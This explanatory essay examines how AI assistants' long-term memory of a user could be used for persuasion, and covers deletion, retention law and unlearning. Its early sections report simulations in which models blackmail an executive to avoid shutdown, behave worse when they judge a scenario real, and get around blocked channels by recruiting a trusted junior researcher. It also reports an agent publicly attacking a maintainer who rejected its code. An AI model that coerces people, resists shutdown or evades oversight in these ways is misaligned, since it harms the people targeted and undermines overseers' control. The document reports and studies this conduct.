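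The researchers built the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that honest appeals to Kyle had failed and that nobody senior could be reached in time. An agent in a real company would usually have other choices. The researchers also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have encouraged the models to connect them, and they had revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

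In another 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 59 of the 107 runs that it called real and in 21 of the 324 that it called a test. Artificial scenarios might therefore understate the problem, but a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

### What later models did

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests. The paper attributes the earlier blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Given a mailbox and a dramatic situation, the model apparently fell back on how AIs behave in its training text, including science fiction.

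Training an experimental model on thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained why the behaviour was right reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. Training on advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. This is encouraging for users like Ana, because lessons from such different situations may also carry over to how a model handles a private inbox. Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

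Other companies' models have improved too. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, newer models from several companies refused, though some answers hit the length limit mid-refusal. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios because these have been online since 2025. There is also some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with knowing it was being tested.

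A zero score for blackmail also doesn't rule out gentler kinds of influence. In one of the simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at Anthropic that believed the company had published a misleading safety result. Managers told Atlas to drop the matter, and the system blocked its attempt to email outside reviewers. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it had helped before. In its reasoning, it described her as scared but possibly willing to act. It gave her evidence, kept her informed, and drafted a harmless-looking question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

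Atlas had good reason for concern. It warned Jenny about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to act, and she often contacted it first. The researchers have no reliable estimate of how often models do this. But Jenny's case resembles Ana's more closely than the blackmail case does, because Atlas knew who trusted it, what she feared and how to make the next step feel small.

Lynch and colleagues also describe one incident outside a simulation. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Lynch and colleagues don't mention any stored record of the volunteer, so the incident isn't evidence that a memory store helped the agent.

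### Would a far more capable system need the records?

A system much better than people at persuasion might not need five years of Ana's chats. It could ask her a few good questions and work out from her answers, within one conversation, what would persuade her. It might also succeed with arguments that work on nearly everyone. Beth Barnes suggests in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuading most people may take little more than standard tactics, such as rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy.

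The evidence so far supports this objection. AI has already out-persuaded elite debaters without a profile of the listener. A longer history also does little to improve guesses about some traits. The model in Zaman and Garimella's test guessed gender almost as well from a small part of a history as from all of it. If persuasion depends on general traits, most of Ana's record adds little.

Individual facts are different because some can't be inferred, however capable the system is. Ana may have typed the sum she lent Marta only once, with no other record of it. A system without that message could ask her, but she might refuse or wonder why it was asking. By 2028 she may also have stopped talking about the separation, which her 2026 chats describe week by week.

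A system that has the record can also prepare an approach, and choose which day to use it, before Ana types anything. Without the record, it has to learn about her while they talk, when she can notice where its questions are leading.

Records matter even more for choosing whom to influence. Suppose someone wants to pressure a person who works at a certain bank, is in debt and has a secret, and one user in 100,000 fits that description. A memory store covering 1.2 billion people would contain about 12,000 of them, and a model could search for them. Without the store, the model would have to question about 100,000 people to find one. The persuasion experiments couldn't measure this advantage because their participants had signed up for a study and weren't picked from millions by the persuader.

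The records would probably matter most to a system that can use them well but still needs them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would have many other ways to achieve its goals. A record of Ana's quarrel with her sister would be of little use to it unless Ana controlled something it needed.

### Barnes's case for taking persuasion seriously

Barnes wrote her essay before ChatGPT existed and drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also works on the risks of advanced AI. She begins with reasons to doubt that people are easily persuaded. Political campaigns seem to change few minds, and evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers. Friends and partners probably have much more influence because they have time and trust. No campaign can give every voter a close friend, but an AI that people talk to every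 day could play that role.

She describes three systems and estimates how likely each is to become possible at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans. She assumes about $100 million of dedicated effort and calls the estimates "very made-up numbers".

| System | What it would achieve with about half of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
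| Companion | After some months they are attached to it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They seek its advice on questions where they can't check the answer, and let it filter their news | 30% |

The case of the assistant is closest to Ana's. She sees that her assistant is right about suppliers and schedules, so she starts to believe it about matters she can't check. Barnes adds that such a system doesn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as the person comes back before the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion largely fades within months, but that is less reassuring for Ana because she rarely goes a day without talking to her assistant.

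Parts of this scenario have come true, though less completely than Barnes imagined. Garimella found signs that some users relied on ChatGPT for advice, but far fewer than half did so for any one kind of advice. Barnes also expected people to become locked in to one assistant, but users can now take their history to a competitor.

She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems seizing power in pursuit of the wrong goals, though the two overlap. Her preferred defence is truthful AI that helps people filter out manipulation. People would need to adopt it early, because whoever controls powerful persuasive AI could later take over any scheme for certifying which systems are truthful. She also warns against training on simple user feedback, because asking people whether an answer convinced them is much easier than checking whether it was correct.

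Stored records play only a small part in the essay. Barnes notes that knowing how someone's beliefs fit together allows more targeted persuasion, but her main argument is about time and trust. That argument would apply even to an assistant that retained nothing from one day to the next, as long as people kept coming back to it.

### Whether AI safety neglects privacy

Some people concerned about AI argue that safety researchers should pay more attention to privacy, because a future system can't use a record it never gets. Sceptics reply that it is too late for most adults, who have spent decades posting in public and sending messages that companies can read. They argue that each new message probably reveals less than the one before, and that someone of Ana's age has already given away nearly everything useful.

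That reply works better for general traits than for specific facts, as with the objection about superintelligence. Ana's public posts may reveal her politics and sense of humour, but probably not what she wrote to her husband and deleted. Public posts can also end up in any company's model, while her chats are available only to those who hold them or break in. Information also goes out of date. A 2024 description of Ana as married and worried about her heart may be wrong on both counts by 2028.

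How much privacy matters for safety depends on where the dangerous aim would come from. If it came from the model, better training could remove it, and keeping records from the model would be a second safeguard. If it came from a provider, a government or a thief, a perfectly obedient model would make things worse, because it would do what they asked. Limiting the records would still help. Ana would also lose some of the benefits of memory, so the argument for privacy is stronger for records that rarely help her.

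Individuals are unlikely to solve this problem themselves, because keeping a separate identity for every website takes constant effort and most people will choose convenience. Providers are much better placed to act, since one change to their systems affects every user.

### From one person to a society

A provider or government that could slightly influence each user could do so with millions of people. If personalised messages changed the votes of one person in 200, they would change 50,000 votes among 10 million people, enough to decide a close election. Outsiders might struggle to notice, because each person would see a different message in a private conversation. But that total depends on the small effects all favouring the same side and lasting until polling day. Friends, news and rival campaigns would also counter the messages, some of them using AI.

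Barnes describes a more lasting change. Movements that spread aggressively already tend to grow, but they lose members and their message changes as people pass it on. Persuasive AI could reduce both problems. People might then fear the other side's systems and let their children use only assistants that share their views, until groups could barely cooperate or an authoritarian state became very hard to remove. One reader of the essay thought it more likely that AI would have its effect by ordinary means, making censorship far cheaper and propaganda about twice as effective, without the use of charming AI companions.

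People might also adapt. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which its author labels as speculation, discusses software that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. It also raises the possibility that most people already distrust clever arguments and judge the speaker instead. Such distrust would limit manipulation but also make honest persuasion harder. Barnes herself thinks earlier fears about social media were probably exaggerated.

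The steps from Ana's record to an effect on society have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A successor can use a record built up under earlier models | Shown in existing products |
| AI can change opinions without a personal record | Shown in short conversations, though the effect largely fades |
| A model can find a compromising fact in private messages and use it as leverage | Shown in simulations designed to provoke it |
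| A long record gives an assistant much more influence over personal decisions | Plausible but untested |
| Someone searches many users' records for people to pressure | Plausible, since the records exist and models can search them |
| A model uses a real person's stored record against them on its own initiative | Conjecture, based on simulations |
| Personalised influence reshapes what a whole society believes | Conjecture |

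## What deletion removes and what it leaves

In January 2028 Ana decides that no future model should know about her quarrel with Marta. She deletes the March 2025 conversation from ChatGPT, and it disappears from her screen at once. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, and support staff can't restore it.

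The loan is still recorded elsewhere. ChatGPT may have written a saved memory about it and mentioned it in the memory summary. If ChatGPT quoted the message when Ana asked about seating at her father's birthday dinner, that later chat contains the quotation. Marta's email is still in the connected inbox, and if Ana moved her history to Gemini, Google has the original message too.

If no copy of the chat survives, deleting it keeps a later model from reading exactly what she typed that evening. But the model would still have the information that the sisters fell out over money.

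### Where the copies are in ChatGPT

| Copy | What Ana has to do | How long removal takes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat | Delete it (archiving keeps it) | Up to 30 days | Copies no longer linked to her account, and anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| A saved memory | Delete the entry | OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat it came from |
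| The memory summary | Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | No fixed period | The chats, which ChatGPT can use to write a new summary if she turns memory on again |
| Files in a project or custom assistant | Delete the file, the project or the assistant | Up to 30 days | Chats that discuss the file |
| Content from a connected account | Disconnect the account and delete every chat that used it | Access stops on disconnection; the chats take up to 30 days | The original emails, and notes in memory |
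| Safety copies | Nothing she can do | Up to 30 days for temporary chats; no fixed period for banned content | Whatever OpenAI still needs for security |
| Training data | Turn off the training setting beforehand | No fixed period | De-identified copies, and models already trained on them |
| Marta's chats about Ana | Nothing; only Marta can delete them | – | All of it |

Ana could easily miss the files in ChatGPT's Library. ChatGPT keeps them separately from the chats where she uploaded them, so she has to delete both. In company workspaces, OpenAI's backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days.

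Switching memory off doesn't delete Ana's chats. If her account has a "Reference chat history" setting and she turns it off, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but her saved memories stay. OpenAI may still use some context for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations, whatever her memory settings are.

If Ana removes the loan from her summary but keeps the chats that mention it, the background process that writes the summary could add it again. She would do better to delete those chats first and then the entries. Even then, some information may remain, because OpenAI describes the "Delete and turn off memory" option as removing the information shown in the summary, and the summary can leave things out.

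Deletion takes the most work with connected accounts. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a conversation also deletes the app data retained in it. But deleting chats and memories doesn't disconnect the app, so the assistant could read Marta's email again the next day. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may also receive relevant parts of a conversation and, where permitted, relevant memories. The app's provider then handles them under its own terms, and Ana has to ask that company to delete them.

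Some records exist because a user asked for deletion. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) provides for keeping an audit record of each erasure request, so that the company can show it complied. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248, or 98%. The completed total includes requests completed only in part, so it doesn't show how often some data remained.

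### How long the other companies keep chats

Deleting a chat with Claude can also leave behind notes made from it, and the newest memory system leaves more than the legacy one did. The legacy system was worse at keeping up with a conversation, but when a user deleted one, its content also left the daily summary. In the current system, Anthropic keeps memory entries after the user deletes the conversation they came from. To remove them, the user has to delete each entry or reset memory completely. Pausing memory keeps all the entries.

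Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop personalising answers with it. To stop Gemini from using a detail from Gmail or another connected Google app, Google says users must delete every chat containing the detail and disconnect the app, because Gemini could get it again from either source. If a user deletes the original email, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the change. Deleting a shared chat does not delete its public link.

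The periods below apply to personal accounts and come from OpenAI's policies, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Removal begins immediately |
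| Copies used to improve models | De-identified; no fixed period | De-identified; up to 5 years | Chats seen by human reviewers: up to 3 years |
| Chats that break the rules | No fixed period | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years | No fixed period |

Of the three companies, only Google automatically deletes ordinary chats after a set period. If Ana had used Gemini with the default setting, Google would have deleted her 2024 questions about palpitations by 2026. Instructions she had asked Gemini to save would have stayed until she removed them.

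The expiry date doesn't apply to chats that Google's human reviewers have read. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete them. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, though reviewers may still see some for safety. While it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Turning it back on restores Gemini's access to any apps the user had connected before, including any the user has forgotten.

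If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The longer period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes after turning the setting on. If Ana had used Claude, one follow-up question in an old conversation about her heart could have made that conversation eligible for training. If she later deleted it, Anthropic would not use it in future training, but it would remain in training runs already under way and in finished models. Anthropic separately keeps the data connected with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years.

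Meta has no comparable fixed retention periods. Under the general privacy policy in force when it began using AI chats for advertising in December 2025, Meta would keep information for as long as it needed it for its products, to meet its legal obligations or to protect its interests, and would decide how long that was case by case. Users could delete their conversations with the assistant, but the policy set no expiry date for conversations they didn't delete.

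### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a court order temporarily overrode OpenAI's 30-day rule. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence that it reproduced their articles. They argued that OpenAI's deletions were destroying this evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted.

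This was a legal hold, a requirement to keep records because a court case may need them. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing any of their data.

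Suppose that in June 2025 Ana had deleted the chat about the quarrel. It would have vanished from her history as usual, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy. The company stored such copies separately, let only a small legal and security team access them, and could use them only to meet its legal obligations. A successor model would therefore not have found the chat when answering her. But the promise she relied on when she deleted it would no longer have been true, and no setting could have changed that.

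OpenAI fought the order, calling it an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. As a litigant, OpenAI also had an interest in keeping evidence from the publishers, which may have shaped its account of the dispute. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it was still storing limited data from April to September but was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. At that point, it had given the Times none of the stored data.

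The largest disclosure ordered later involved different chats, mostly ones that people had never deleted. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Ana's first questions about palpitations date from the sampled period, though any particular conversation was unlikely to be included.

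Removing names makes such a disclosure much safer but not harmless. Zaman and Garimella's tests on filtered histories showed how much a model can guess without names. A single conversation gives a model far less information than a complete history, unless the conversation is about something only one person could have written.

### What European law requires

The GDPR applies to an assistant's records about people in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has kept very similar rules. Purpose limitation, one of several requirements in Article 5, means that a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and can't then use it in ways incompatible with them. Ana asked about her heart to get an answer. To use that question to choose adverts, the provider has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one or find another legal ground, such as her consent.

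A more capable model answering the same kinds of questions is harder to challenge, because the stated purpose hasn't changed. Article 35 may matter more here, because it requires companies to assess processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people and to review that assessment when the risk changes. On my reading, a successor that can infer much more from old chats arguably changes the risk even if the database is identical. A provider could answer that better safeguards cancel out the better inference.

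Storage limitation, also in Article 5, allows a company to keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, but the law sets no fixed period. A provider can argue that it needs to store old chats until the user says otherwise because people expect to find them. That argument is good for the chats, which Ana may want to reread, but weaker for an old safety log or a profile entry she has never seen.

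Article 15 gives Ana a right of access, which includes a copy of her data and an explanation of why the company holds it, who receives it and how long the company will keep it. Article 17 lets her have data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it or she withdraws the consent its use depended on. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. It can refuse to erase data for several reasons, such as needing it for legal claims. Article 20 lets her take data to another provider in a format that software can read.

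These rights depend partly on the company's legal ground for using the data. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, on its own legitimate interests to improve its models, and on consent for Gemini's memory feature. Users can withdraw their consent to memory at any time. To stop a use based on legitimate interests, they have to object, and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. The right to portability covers only data that a company processes on the basis of consent or a contract.

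People have weaker rights over what a company infers about them than over what they typed. A note that Ana seems financially anxious is personal data if it relates to her, so she can ask to see it. But Article 20, which lets her move her data to another service, covers only data she "provided". European regulators interpret this to include records of her activity but not what the company inferred from them, so she could take her chats to a competitor without the profile. Correcting the note is also hard, because the right to correction applies to inaccurate data and it is difficult to prove that a guess about someone's state of mind is wrong. Erasure may be easier, since she can argue that nobody needs the guess.

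Marta has the same basic rights over notes in her sister Ana's profile that make Marta identifiable. Google relies on legitimate interests when Gemini processes information about people whom its users mention, so Marta could object. Getting a copy of a note may be harder, because Article 15 also protects the rights of others and the note might reveal what Ana had said in confidence. The provider would have to weigh Marta's access against Ana's privacy, so it couldn't handle the request through a settings page alone.

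Regulators have decided little about how long an assistant may keep memories of a user. In the nearest well-known case, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal ground for processing users' data, had given inadequate privacy information and had lacked effective age checks. Those findings matter for any companion app that stores what users confide, but the decision didn't set a retention period for memory.

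### How the United States differs

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so Ana's rights there would depend on her state. California's privacy law gives people the right to see their data and have it deleted, normally within 45 days. It is also clearer than the GDPR about inferences. It counts them as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business generated internally.

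California's right to delete is narrower. It covers information the business collected from the consumer, which plainly includes Ana's chats but may exclude conclusions the company drew or facts that Marta supplied. Virginia's law also covers data "obtained about" the consumer. Two people with identical profiles could therefore have different deletion rights in different states.

American companies also rely heavily on de-identification. Under its US policy, OpenAI may keep and use data that no longer identifies the person, and it commits not to re-identify that data unless the law requires it. California's law excludes properly de-identified data from most of its rules. The GDPR exempts only anonymous data, meaning data that can't be linked to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Removing Ana's name and account number may not meet that test if the text still describes her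 employer, her sister and the date of her separation. As models get better at combining such details, fewer old records will meet it.

### Why a trained model is hard to clean

A provider can find and delete a database entry, but training spreads the effect of Ana's sentence about Marta's loan across billions of weights, which the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it does. Nobody can identify which of those weights store the information about the loan.

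The only way to remove the sentence cleanly is to retrain the model without it. For a large model this takes months and an enormous amount of money, so researchers look for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into separate shards, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. To delete a person's data, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that is about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

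The saving disappears when many people request deletion. If 100 requests each affect one of 20 shards at random, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is (19/20)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so nearly every shard needs retraining. OpenAI's 2024 total averages roughly 2,050 deletion requests a day, so 100 arrive in about 70 minutes, though many of those people's chats may never have been used for training. Splitting the data also lowers quality, because each small model learns from much less text than one large model would.

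Other methods leave the model whole and adjust it until it stops giving the unwanted answer. They take far less computation, but the answer may still be recoverable. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used existing unlearning methods on a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. The facts were independent, so relearning some shouldn't have restored the others if unlearning had erased them. But the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the information.

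Even compressing a model can bring information back. Companies often compress models by storing the weights with fewer digits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression, and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

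These experiments used information the models could already reproduce, such as facts that appear many times in training text. Ana's remark about the loan appears once, and a model may never be able to repeat it. If it can't, the risk is lower, but successful removal is also hard to prove, because the model couldn't repeat the remark before unlearning either.

In their 2026 terms, the companies don't promise to remove information about individuals from finished models. Anthropic tells users that deleted data remains in models it has already trained. OpenAI accepts requests to correct or remove false statements ChatGPT makes about a person, and considers them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". In practice, a company can block an answer with a filter, which helps the person concerned but doesn't change the model's weights.

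In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised that under European law a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data or get it through ordinary questions. Regulators have to judge this case by case. American authorities have occasionally gone further and made a company destroy its model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, as well as the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

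That remedy punishes a company for taking data improperly, and nobody will destroy a general-purpose model to remove one conversation that Ana regrets. To keep a sentence out of the weights, she has to turn off the training setting or use a temporary chat before she types it.

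## What shorter retention would change

To remove the quarrel with Marta from her record, Ana has to remember what she typed and find every copy. A retention limit would delete old chats whether or not she remembered them. If OpenAI had deleted every chat after twelve months, her message about the loan would have disappeared in March 2026, and no model released after that could have read it.

A shorter retention limit would protect some facts much better than others. Ana writes about her job almost every week, so even a one-month limit would leave plenty of evidence of what she does. But she may have mentioned only once that she was taking a particular medicine, and a limit would probably remove that permanently.

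### How a limit affects common and rare facts

The following calculation is an illustration and uses no data from real users. Suppose Ana mentions a certain fact at random times, r times a month on average, and the provider deletes each chat after W months. At any moment, the store contains rW mentions of the fact on average. If each mention is independent of the others, the chance that the store contains none is e^(−rW), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore:

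1 − e^(−rW)

For a fact that Ana mentions once a month on average, a one-month limit gives rW = 1 and a 63% chance. The chance is below 100% because she mentions the fact several times in some months and not at all in others.

| How often Ana mentions the fact, on average | 1-month limit | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
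| Once a year | 8% | 22% | 63% | 78% | 99% |
| Once in five years | 2% | 5% | 18% | 26% | 63% |

Cutting retention from five years to one lowers the chance that the store holds a remark Ana makes once in five years from 63% to 18%, but it makes almost no difference to the chance for a fact she mentions every month. To bring the chance below 10%, the provider would have to delete chats after about six months for the rare remark. For the monthly fact, it would have to delete them after about three days, which would leave the assistant little better than one with no memory.

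Some of the most sensitive subjects are also the rarest. Of the messages with personal information in the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, 0.37% concerned criminal records and 0.11% concerned sexual orientation. There were roughly 230 messages about work or education for every one about sexual orientation. These figures pool all the donors, though, and a person with an upcoming court case may write about it every day.

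The formula assumes that the provider deletes everything on time, that no copies exist elsewhere, and that Ana has used the assistant for at least W months. Its least realistic assumption is that her mentions don't cluster. Suppose she wrote about her new lease thirty times within a few weeks and never again. Thirty mentions over five years average one every two months, so with a twelve-month limit the formula gives a 99.8% chance that the store still contains one. If those few weeks were equally likely to fall at any point in the five years, the real chance is only about 20%. A limit therefore protects information about a past crisis better than the table suggests, but it doesn't protect Ana during the crisis, when she is easiest to influence.

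A more capable successor also weakens the limit, because it can learn the same fact from more kinds of remark. Suppose the old model recognised Ana's money troubles only when she stated them, once every five years, while its successor also recognises five kinds of hint, each as frequent as the direct statements. The successor's r is then six times as high, and with a twelve-month limit its chance of finding at least one clue is 70%, compared with 18% for the old model.

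### How a lasting summary defeats the limit

Limiting how long chats are kept achieves much less if a program summarises them first and the summary never expires. Suppose Ana has used the assistant for T months and a share s of her mentions goes into a permanent summary. The chats still contain all her mentions from the last W months, and the summary contains a share s of the older ones, so W in the formula becomes W + s(T − W).

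With a twelve-month limit, five years of use and half of Ana's mentions summarised, the store is as likely to contain the fact as it would be under a three-year limit, because 12 + 0.5 × 48 = 36 months. For a remark she makes about once in five years, the chance rises from 18% to 45%. If every mention reaches the summary, the chance is 63%, the same as with no limit. The limit would still remove her wording and any details the summary left out.

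The effect of shorter retention depends largely on how the provider updates the summary. If a program rewrites it from the surviving chats each time, anything in a deleted chat drops out at the next rewrite. If the program edits the previous summary instead, an old conclusion can stay indefinitely. OpenAI's background process revises existing entries, so a retention limit that covers only chats could easily leave the loan in Ana's profile.

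Advertising systems make summaries too, in a form that no user could check. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Russian search company Yandex that condenses up to 8,192 of a person's searches, clicks and other events into a fixed-length list of numbers. A smaller model combines this list with recent events to predict whether the person will click on an advert. In live tests, the system raised revenue from search advertising by 2.26%. Yandex recalculates the list from the person's history after an ad click, and once a week for less active users, so a limit on the history would soon affect the list. But if a company only added new events to an old list, traces of deleted events could remain.

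### Why an early portion is not a recent window

Zaman and Garimella's model could often infer a user's country and gender from only 5% of their history. That 5% always started from the day the account opened, whereas a retention limit keeps the most recent part of the history.

Ana's first 5% runs from January to March 2023, when she was living with her husband and hadn't yet asked about her heart. Her last 5% runs from October to December 2027, more than a year after the separation began. A model could probably work out her country from either period. It would be wrong about her marriage if it had only the early period, and it might not learn about her palpitations from either.

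The timing of disclosures supports the idea that retention limits remove a lot of personal information without hiding recurring traits. The donors' messages with personal information were spread fairly evenly, with 52.2% in the first half of an average history. If this holds throughout a history, keeping only the latest fifth would delete about four-fifths of those messages. The remaining fifth would still contain most of what Ana mentions all the time. Zaman and Garimella measured position by number of messages rather than by date, and someone who uses the assistant more each year would have more than a fifth of her messages in the last of five years.

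Researchers could test a retention limit directly by giving a model only the last 5%, 10% or 20% of each donated history. The closest published test compares the beginning and end of a history, but it measures how well a model picks personalised answers, not how well it guesses traits.

### How much history a good answer needs

People value a long memory. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants said memory saved them time, kept continuity between tasks and gave them answers that suited their habits. One participant doubted that a company would really delete anything from its database. A retention limit might therefore reassure such users only if outsiders could check that the company followed it.

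Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, tested how much of that memory a model has to read. They used 180 requests from invented users, whose conversation histories were written by a language model and averaged about 157,000 characters. For each request, a model chose the most suitable of four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one request, a user asked how to treat early signs of ageing, and the right choice depended on a passing remark that the user preferred modern skincare to traditional remedies.

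| What the model read | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| The most recent part | 4.4% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| The earliest part | 4.8% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| The first half | 49.6% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Sentences similar to the request | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| A summary by a language model | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Everything | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
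| Only the passage with the relevant preference | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The selected sentences worked about as well as the whole history, but a program had picked them from the complete history after seeing the request. Nobody could have known in advance which sentences to keep and which 95% of the history to delete. The most recent 4.4%, which is what a strict time limit would leave, provided only 19% of the full history's benefit for GPT-5.6-terra and 37% for Claude.

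Ana would probably lose less than that under a twelve-month limit. She would keep one of her five years of history, and people's questions tend to concern recent events more often than these invented requests do. The last row of the table also shows that irrelevant history makes answers worse, since both models scored 15.6 points higher with the relevant passage alone. But with 180 requests the margins of error are wide, and the selected sentences could be several points better or worse than the full history.

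The short versions did badly on the 30 requests where the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. Both models did 16.7 points worse with the selected sentences than with the full history, and 33.3 points worse with the summary. GPT-5.6-terra did worse with the summary (40%) than with no history at all (47%). Hayashi and Shin suggest that the short versions contained the preference but not the request to forget it, though they didn't test this explanation. They conclude that deletion has to apply to the stored history itself. A retention limit could cause the same failure if the chat with Ana's request to forget a preference expired but the preference stayed in the summary.

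Giving a model more records about a person can also make its results worse. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, tried different numbers of past records on six tasks, including rating products and writing news headlines. Quality was highest with five records per request. With ten, it was slightly lower, and the share of cases where the records made the result worse than using none rose from 23.2% to 31.7%. They then trained a program to stop adding records once more would no longer help. It gave better results than the older methods with only about 510 tokens of history per request, but it too chose from a larger stored history.

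Liu and colleagues also replaced people's records with similar ones from other users. These still provided about three-fifths of the improvement, measured by how likely the model was to produce the correct answer. On tasks like these, a provider could therefore get much of the benefit from volunteers' examples, without keeping every user's records. This would help less with Ana's family, because nobody else's records would include what Marta had said.

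### What old records are worth to companies

Search companies have tried shorter retention on real users. In April 2008 a group of European privacy regulators recommended that search companies keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Microsoft's Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Regulators were worried partly because AOL had released the searches of 658,000 Americans with their names removed, and reporters had identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches.

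Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tested whether search results got worse after these changes. If they did, people should have had to search again more often. The researchers used data on British internet users to compare how often people went on to another search page, before and after each change and against search engines that hadn't changed. They found no detectable effect, either from these changes or from Yahoo's return to 18 months in April 2011.

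This evidence is weaker than it looks. On average, 0.85% of the visits that followed a search went to search pages. The margin of error for Yahoo's cut includes an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in that share, or roughly a quarter. Google, the market leader, didn't change its policy, so the results cover only two smaller companies. The policies also mainly concerned anonymisation. Microsoft, for example, deleted the internet address attached to each query but could still learn from the query itself.

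Search engines may also have had little use for one person's old searches. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes tests using accounts with different search and click histories, in which Google and Bing apparently adapted results to a user's history only briefly, if at all. An assistant uses old chats to answer the person who wrote them, so it would lose more from a retention limit than a search engine that learns mostly from many users' combined searches.

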